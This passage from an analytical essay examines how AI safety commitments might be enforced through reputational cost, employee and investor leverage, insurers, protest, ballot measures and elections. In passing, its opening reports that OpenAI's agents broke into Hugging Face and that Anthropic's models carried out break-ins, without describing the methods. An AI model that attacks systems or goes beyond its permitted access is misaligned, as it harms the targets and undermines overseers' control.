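The available figures show no sign that customers abandoned OpenAI. The Business Times reported on 13 August that its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two reports may have measured revenue differently, so the true increase could be much smaller. Investors did not seem deterred either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion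 in March.

These numbers make a collapse in trust unlikely, but they can't rule out a substantial reputational penalty. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and demand for a much better model could easily hide the loss of some cautious customers. If annual revenue reached $70 billion but would have reached $75 billion without the incident, the penalty was $5 billion a year even though revenue rose, and nobody can observe the $75 billion. Business customers may also be locked into contracts for months. User numbers would be an even weaker guide, because many people use ChatGPT for free and have little reason to follow news about OpenAI's tests.

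An event study would not have solved this, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in July and had no daily price to examine. The news also came out in pieces over about six weeks, from Hugging Face's first announcement to the detailed reports in late August.

Worried customers also had little reason to switch to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, because on 30 July it disclosed break-ins by its own models. Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of that month, but this was too early to show a reaction. Anthropic's first place in the index does not show that safety increases revenue either. A company with more revenue can afford more safety staff, and good researchers may account for both Anthropic's revenue and its grade.

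A better test would follow similar business customers of several developers and compare how many renewed their contracts before and after each incident. It would work best if one developer had a serious accident while its closest competitor did not.

### Can a government lose its good name?

Governments need others to believe their promises. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that this gives them a reason to comply with treaties even when no court can punish them. A government with a good record can get more in exchange for a promise, because other governments expect it to keep its word. A breach makes its later promises less valuable. Guzman thinks the damage depends on how serious the breach was, why it happened, how clear the rule was and whether other governments know about it.

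Suppose a government could gain $2 billion by breaking an agreement, but expects to negotiate ten more in the coming years. If lost trust would make each of those worth $300 million less to it, breaking this one would cost it $3 billion, so it should comply.

Lending provides some of the best evidence that states have reputations. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz examined three centuries of government borrowing and found that lenders charged untested governments higher interest rates, then lowered them as those governments built up a record of repayment. But lenders, like the investors in the fraud studies, lose their own money if the borrower defaults, so they have good reason to remember past behavior.

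George Downs and Michael Jones object in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has different reputations on different subjects. A government that breaks a fishing agreement may still be a reliable military ally, because its reasons for breaking that agreement don't apply to defence. If only two of the ten future agreements in the example are on a related subject, the breach costs $600 million and is well worth it. A government that cheated on an AI treaty might therefore find it harder to negotiate another AI treaty or an arms control agreement, but could probably still sign trade deals on normal terms.

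Reputations also fade when governments change. Rachel Brewster points out in *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009) that the leaders who decide whether to comply may leave office before their country suffers for a breach, and that other states may judge a new government afresh. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Other countries could reasonably treat an American promise on climate as lasting only until the next election. This weakens deterrence because presidents leave part of the harm from a broken promise to their successors and can't pass on much of the credit for keeping one.

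Guzman himself expects reputation to matter least when the stakes are highest, as in arms control. A race for a decisive lead in AI would be another such case. Rivals such as the United States and China may also have little trust left to lose. Reputation seems better suited to enforcing smaller, frequent duties, such as reporting incidents on time, because each breach gains little and the other side soon has to decide whether to keep cooperating.

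### Naming and shaming

Campaigners and international bodies can try to increase the damage to a violator's reputation by publicising violations. Emilie Hafner-Burton tested this for human rights in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to compare how governments behaved after criticism from the United Nations, non-governmental organisations and the news media.

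Hafner-Burton found that governments often improved political rights after others named them as violators, but they rarely stopped killings, torture and similar abuses, and some committed more of them. She gives two reasons. Some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police and soldiers. Others replace one abuse with another, for example by holding an election under foreign pressure and then terrorising the opposition to win it. Critics also tend to focus on countries where conditions are already getting worse, so some of the later abuses might have happened anyway.

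Publicity can have more effect when it gives funders a reason to act. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found in *The Cost of Shame* (2009) that countries condemned by the UN Commission on Human Rights later received less lending from the World Bank and similar bodies. Aid from individual governments did not fall overall, perhaps because donors had political reasons to keep giving.

A government criticised for its AI projects could make a similar substitution. It might open a safety institute and publish new rules while moving its riskiest work into a classified programme, where critics would have nothing to publicise. Campaigners would do better to demand something outsiders can check and the government can't easily offset elsewhere, such as inspector access to every large data centre, including military ones.

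## Pressure from employees, investors, customers and suppliers

Bad publicity harms a developer more when the people and companies it depends on respond by withdrawing their support. Employees can resign, investors can sell their shares, customers can cancel, and cloud companies or insurers can decline to renew a contract. A group has leverage over a developer if it supplies something hard to replace, its members can act together, and withdrawing would harm them less than it would harm the developer.

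Managers will judge whether a threat to resign is serious by comparing what the resignations would cost the company with what they would cost the employees. Suppose 200 researchers threaten to resign over a skipped safeguard, and losing them would cost the company $4 billion in delayed products. If each researcher would forfeit $1 million in shares by leaving, they would lose $200 million in total, and managers should worry. At $30 million each, the total would be $6 billion, and managers can expect most of the researchers to stay.

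| Group | Hard to replace? | Able to act together? | Cost of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes, for experienced researchers | Yes, within one company | Shares they don't yet own, unless a new employer makes up for them |
| Shareholders and lenders | Only when the developer needs new money | A few large ones can | The returns they expected |
| Large customers | Only if a few provide much of the revenue | Rarely | Small if a rival's model is as good |
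| Cloud and chip suppliers | Yes | There are few of them, but antitrust law limits them | Huge sales, and often the value of their own stakes |
| Insurers | No, if the developer can pay for losses itself | They can adopt the same standard terms | A premium |

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff met all three conditions in November 2023, and they used their leverage against the non-profit board that oversaw the company. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

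OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and three senior researchers resigned by the end of that day (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Investors were also pressing for his return (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to all of its employees (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Altman returned five days after his dismissal. One of the directors, Natasha McCauley, then resigned (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

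No AI company can replace 97% of its staff, and Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's employees would lose little by leaving. They seemed likely to lose more by staying under the board. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead at that valuation after Altman returned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Money may not have been the main motive, since many employees trusted Altman and the board gave them few details that might have changed their minds.

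In their letter, OpenAI's staff claimed the board had said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). But if the directors had held out, Altman and the staff could have continued much of the same research at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say.

This episode suggests that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is worth little when the staff, the investors and the main supplier of computing power all want him back. It wasn't a clean test of safety enforcement, because the board didn't publicly accuse Altman of breaking a safety rule. The same leverage could also protect an oversight body. For example, employees could threaten to leave if a chief executive tried to abolish a safety committee for blocking a release. They would need to know what the committee had found, so overseers who keep their reasons secret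 give up much of this protection.

Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, has given its staff a formal role in such disputes. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through a special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the most weight goes to people who have given up part of their personal gain from a higher share price. But the trust could still lose a dispute much as OpenAI's board did.

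### "Pacing the Frontier"

About a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI is used to build better AI. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

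The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

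*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A letter that the chief executives support can hardly threaten them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff said what they wanted, what they would do if they didn't get it and where they would go. The signatories of the 2026 letter made no threat, and the government they addressed would lose nothing by ignoring them. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the cautious wording let people sign without agreeing that AI development should slow down now. That is probably why so many did. Politicians could still learn from the letter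 that concern about the pace of AI was common inside the companies. According to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 people on it on 28 July withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have thought that signing was risky even with their employer's support.

The two agreements that followed in September, the White House Accord and the US–Chinese plan for a dialogue on AI, set no limit on development. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to them, because the summer's incidents also added pressure for agreements. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still did not offer to slow down on its own, according to thezvi.

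Employees could make a credible threat by signing an assurance contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed, such as 40% of a team. The signers would then be bound to stop working on any model that the company released without the tests in its own safety framework. Nobody would have to go first, and managers would struggle to fire so many people. Refusing the work would also be better than leaving for a rival, which would only move their expertise to another company.

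### What it costs to leave or speak out

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the shares that haven't vested. A rival developer can offer new shares to replace them, but a university or charity usually can't, so unvested shares do more to stop people from leaving the industry than from changing employers. Shares also give employees a direct stake in faster growth.

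Some companies have used exit terms to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they already owned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked developers not to forbid criticism about risks, according to The Hill. Such terms can weaken employees' leverage even if the company never enforces them, because employees will find it harder to act together if they don't know why their colleagues left.

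Anthropic's listing could make its staff more independent. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. Until then, a public revolt that lowered the share price would cost employees who took part a lot of money. Afterwards, those who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign over a principle, but they may instead retire without protesting.

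### Shareholders and lenders

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had first proposed, and the shares ended their first day at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The warnings may even protect Anthropic, because shareholders will find it harder to claim that the company hid a danger it had described.

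OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing until 2027. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman had signalled the company would not go public amid mounting safety risks. Market conditions could also explain the delay, but if safety was the reason, the prospect of selling shares gave OpenAI a motive to avoid further incidents.

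Public investors have little control over Anthropic once they have bought shares. The seven founders own about 10% of the company but hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can sell, but Anthropic doesn't need more money from investors soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion through the listing and a private sale of shares. But it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly four times that total. If its revenue falls short, new investors could demand safety conditions in return for funding.

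A lender has less reason than a shareholder to welcome risk, because it receives the same interest however fast the company grows. But a long pause might also stop a developer from repaying its debts. There is no public evidence that lenders have made safety a condition of financing a frontier developer.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a serious risk. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 Max for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith rather than poor judgement. No court appears to have decided one about a frontier developer's safety oversight.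 Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's mission as an early funder who now owns a competitor, rather than as a shareholder, and a jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

The listing gives Anthropic's shareholders another way to apply pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets investors with $2 million of such a company's listed shares sue over how directors strike that balance. At the first day's closing price, that is about 20,600 Anthropic shares. Most suits would probably fail, because courts defer to directors who make informed decisions without a conflict of interest, but they could still force the company to disclose documents.

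### Customers and suppliers

Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (about $1.1 billion), and neither had a long-term contract. Either could have asked for an outside audit with some hope of getting one. That leverage has probably weakened as Anthropic has gained more large customers. When it filed for its IPO, nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Large customers can also push for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did before barring Anthropic as a supplier.

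Suppliers are much harder to replace. Anthropic depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips, and on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Losing one of them could hurt Anthropic more than any fine under current law. But Amazon expects about $110 billion from its contracts with Anthropic, Google expects at least $125 billion, and each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion. Seven suppliers, including Nvidia and TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares at the listing. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose sales and lower the value of its investment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell competing models, so if one of them cut Anthropic off over safety, customers and regulators might suspect that safety was a pretext.

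These contracts also make it more expensive for Anthropic to slow down, because it must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the computers. About $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, an average of $191 million a day. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but its bill would stay much the same.

### Insurers

Insurers seem well placed to demand safeguards, because they lose money when accidents happen and gain little from faster AI development, but many have tried to avoid the risk instead. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions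 for generative AI in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. One standard form removes cover for any injury or property damage arising from generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. The filings don't show how many policies contain these exclusions.

A rich developer can keep operating without insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using its investors' money to pay for lawsuits. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic incident.

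Exclusions may put more pressure on individual directors. Berkley also introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, according to Carrier Management (2026). Without insurance, directors in a case like Boeing's might have to pay a settlement themselves. Businesses that use AI could also lose coverage for damage it causes, which would give them a reason to make developers accept liability. Some insurers may instead charge extra for AI risks, and would then have a reason to check a developer's safeguards before setting the price. No public evidence so far shows that an insurer has made a frontier developer change its safeguards.

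### When safety pays better than speed

An investor can profit from a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose an investor has $1 million in a developer, and skipping a safeguard has a 99% chance of raising the investment's value by 20% and a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes the investment out. Skipping the safeguard raises the investment's expected value by $188,000, so the investor wants the developer to skip it, no matter how many outsiders the accident would harm.

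If the investor also owns $99 million of shares in other companies and the accident would cut their value by 20%, the expected loss on those shares is $198,000, which is more than the expected gain. Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry. Funds that track a stock index own shares in hundreds of companies, and one research firm expects that by the end of 2026 they will have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. These funds can't outvote the founders, but they have a financial reason to support safety laws that apply to every developer.

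Employees and suppliers would also fare better under a common rule than if one company held back alone. If Anthropic paused alone, its employees' shares would lose value and its suppliers could lose future orders as customers moved to competitors. These losses would be smaller if every frontier developer had to pause, because Anthropic would keep its position. This helps explain why employees who did not threaten their own companies were willing to ask the US government for tools that could slow all of the companies.

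## Public mobilisation: protest, elections and campaigns

Voters can punish a government, whereas the employees who signed Pacing the Frontier had no way to punish the one they addressed. Campaigners can also put pressure on companies directly. But a single voter or protester achieves almost nothing, so each has to guess whether enough others will act.

### A line that citizens can see

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats resistance to a ruler as a coordination problem. The ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and can stay in power with the support of either one. If both resist when the ruler breaks a rule, the ruler falls.

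For example, each group might get 3 while the ruler keeps the rule and 1 if the ruler breaks it and gets away with it. A group that resists loses 1. If both resist, they restore the rule and end up with 2 each, while a group that resists alone fails and gets 0. The table shows the results after a breach, with A's first.

| | B resists | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A does nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

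Each group does best by doing what the other does. Group A should resist if it thinks Group B is more than 50% likely to join in. Citizens who expect others to stay silent will therefore stay silent too, even if all of them hate what the ruler did.

Suppose the ruler's payoff is 2 for keeping the rule, 5 for an unpunished breach and 0 for losing power. The threat of resistance then deters a breach only if the chance that both groups resist is at least 60%. If the rule is vague, each group might have a 70% chance of regarding a given act as a breach. If they judge independently, both will see a breach only 49% of the time, so the ruler breaks the rule. If the citizens care just as much about the rule but it is clear enough for each group to recognise a breach 95% of the time, the chance of joint resistance rises to 90% and the ruler complies.

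The problem is harder when the ruler cheats only A and shares the proceeds with B. B then does better by standing aside, and will defend A only if it expects to need A's help later. Weingast's main historical example is England after 1688, when rival parties agreed on a list of things the king could not do. A government that waived a safety rule for a favoured developer could similarly divide the public, because some voters would gain jobs or cheaper services.

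Citizens often fail to coordinate even when much more is at stake. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which leaders began to dismantle democracy. Nearly 70% of them ended in authoritarian rule, though most countries whose democracies broke down in recent decades later recovered.

### Mass campaigns and the 3.5% figure

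In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively participated at its peak. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) popularised this finding, claiming that such movements "have never failed".

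Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, now calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, so reaching that figure isn't necessary either. According to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the original dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and ignored unarmed violence such as stone-throwing. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the dataset.

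In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, but a much smaller movement might be enough to get an AI law enforced. The campaigns in the data mostly tried to overthrow a government or end an occupation, whereas a government can enforce an AI law without giving up power. Public support may also matter more than the size of the crowd. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Library, describes large-scale participation as usually "the tip of the iceberg" of public support.

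### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer precedent, because it sought to limit a dangerous technology that two rival powers were developing. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour in 1983.

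Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its nuclear arsenal. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Three years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range missiles.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner thinks antinuclear protest did a great deal to change Reagan's policy, while others give more weight to Gorbachev or to the American military build-up. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf makes the narrower claim that protest helped get the US government to negotiate. This is easier to believe, because talks on long-range weapons opened in the same month as the New York march, whereas the missile treaty came after the movement had faded. If he is right, public pressure can help start negotiations, but that is little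 evidence of whether the public would have noticed or punished a later violation.

### Protests against companies

*Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), by Brayden King and Sarah Soule, is an event study of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Protests hurt share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers and when they attracted more press coverage. They hurt share prices less when the media had already covered the company heavily, probably because investors learned little from the protest.

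These findings imply that frontier developers are poor targets for protest, because newspapers write about them every day and a protest over a skipped test for biological risks would not be about their workers or customers.

### What happened to the cage-free pledges

Campaigners can make a company keep a promise without affecting its share price. Around 2015 and 2016, animal-welfare groups persuaded most large American grocers and restaurant chains to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, typically by 2025. The groups often targeted one company at a time with protests and advertisements until it signed. They then tracked the results, for example through Compassion in World Farming's regular report *EggTrack*, which named companies and listed their promises and progress.

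The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, has reported that companies around the world fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges that had fallen due. That is a high rate for promises with no legal force, but it counts a small restaurant chain as much as a large supermarket, regardless of how many eggs each uses. In the United States, only about 40% of laying hens were cage-free by the end of 2024.

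McDonald's met its American pledge to use only cage-free eggs about two years early. Kroger, one of the largest US grocers, replaced its goal of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with roughly 70% by 2030. Companies that fell behind blamed bird flu, short supply and shoppers who preferred cheaper eggs. Campaigners protested and criticised these companies by name, but there is little sign that they lost many customers. Some of the progress came from laws rather than pledges. California's voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in 2018, and several other states passed similar laws.

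The cage-free campaign had the kind of clear test that Weingast's citizens need. A hen is either in a cage or not, and the promise had a date, so activists in many groups could agree that a company had missed it. A promise to deploy a model only when safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk has no clear threshold or deadline. Campaigners would do better to focus on the parts of AI pledges that have both, such as the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor.

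A protest against Google shows how a gap in a pledge can help a company avoid being held to it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they test their models for severe risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document for the model until weeks later. That June, the campaign group PauseAI gathered a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. Both sides had some support for their position, because the Seoul text set no deadline for a safety report and Google had called the first release experimental.

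### Street protests and boycotts over AI

AI safety protests have stayed small. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in October 2026, a small group held signs outside City Hall, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

A consumer boycott attracted more people, but it wasn't about a safety pledge. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a group supporting Trump. The campaign grew when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. OpenAI's revenue kept growing, so the boycott may have influenced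 the company more through embarrassment than lost sales.

### What people tell pollsters

Many more people share the protesters' worries than protest. In a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

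These opinions don't yet add up to a clear demand that a government could defy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it, but that most also want their country to develop it faster than China. A president who let a developer ignore a limit could claim to be serving voters' wish to outpace China. Voters may also not know which party to punish. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and that those who chose a party split almost evenly between the two.

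### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures concerning data centres, which AI depends on. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 such measures in ten states, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly because they cover different dates or kinds of measure. Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), show that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured tighter limits.

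More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A campaign group claimed that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Of the successful restrictions, 21 were in Ohio, so the result was less national than it may appear.

The ballot measures gave voters a clear line, which AI safety rules lack, because anyone can see a data centre being built. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. This pre-commitment binds local officials much more tightly than a pledge would.

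But the voters were mostly voting on issues other than AI safety. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. A developer that moves a data centre to another county can train the same model there, with or without the same safeguards.

The measures may not slow construction much either. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. The bans could affect future projects more, because a ban works best before construction starts.

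### Was AI an issue in the midterms?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same election, and some of them presented this as a verdict on the AI industry. How much AI appeared to matter to voters depended heavily on how pollsters asked. The October survey here is from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and the other figures are from the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

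| What pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| The most important issue in your vote for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Issues that are very important to your vote | AI 44%, the economy 84% |
| Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | Yes for 57% in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi |

The answers are compatible because many voters cared about AI but hardly any put it first. Politicians mainly need to fear issues that can change votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News (2026) attributes the overall result to inflation, the economy and disapproval of Trump.

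AI may have decided some close races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin, an Ohio professor who found broad opposition to data centres in the state but warned against a simple causal explanation. Brown had already served three terms in the Senate and ran in a very good year for Democrats.

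Campaign professionals evidently thought the issue would help their candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it had an interest in a high count, but the increase is too large to be explained by generous counting.

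### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their owners also tried to influence who would write the rules. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

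Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The spending against Bores may have warned other legislators that writing an AI law can hurt their careers, but his position on AI will probably still be represented in Congress.

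In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Both networks had largely avoided competitive general-election races, putting only 5% of their direct spending into them, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that candidates whom each network had supported in primaries went on to win seats.

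Money may still be useful to the industry despite the losses. Most candidates from an unpopular president's party would have struggled with or without the industry's money, and a donor can gain influence over a winner without deciding the race. Stan reports that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

### From votes to policy

Few policies had changed by early December. The new Congress had not yet met, and Cato expects the White House, which prefers self-regulation, to resist broad AI legislation. States may move sooner. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. As governors they can slow construction, but none of them won office by promising to check whether AI developers follow their own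 safety frameworks.

The administration set dates for the White House Accord a month after the election. It may have been responding to public concern, but the summer's incidents and the companies' requests for rules are at least as likely to explain the timing.

### Fading attention and hidden breaches

Public attention may not last until a promise comes due. The economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how the public becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers what solving it would require, and gradually loses interest. The freeze movement followed roughly this course. A developer that expects interest to fade can make a promise while the public is alarmed and weaken it two years later, when fewer people are watching. The cage-free groups dealt with this by employing staff to track pledges for a decade, so the public had to pay attention only when the staff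 found a company behind schedule.

Most breaches of AI rules are also hard to see and even harder to explain to the public. Voters can't judge whether a test for biological risks was adequate as easily as they can react to a photograph of a caged hen. Public pressure therefore depends on auditors and whistleblowers to explain technical failures in terms voters can understand, such as that a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised.

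Authoritarian governments try to stop citizens from coordinating. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but deleted posts about gatherings and other collective action, even when the posts supported the government. In Weingast's model, it is efficient to censor posts that help people coordinate, because angry citizens are harmless to a ruler as long as each expects the others to stay at home.

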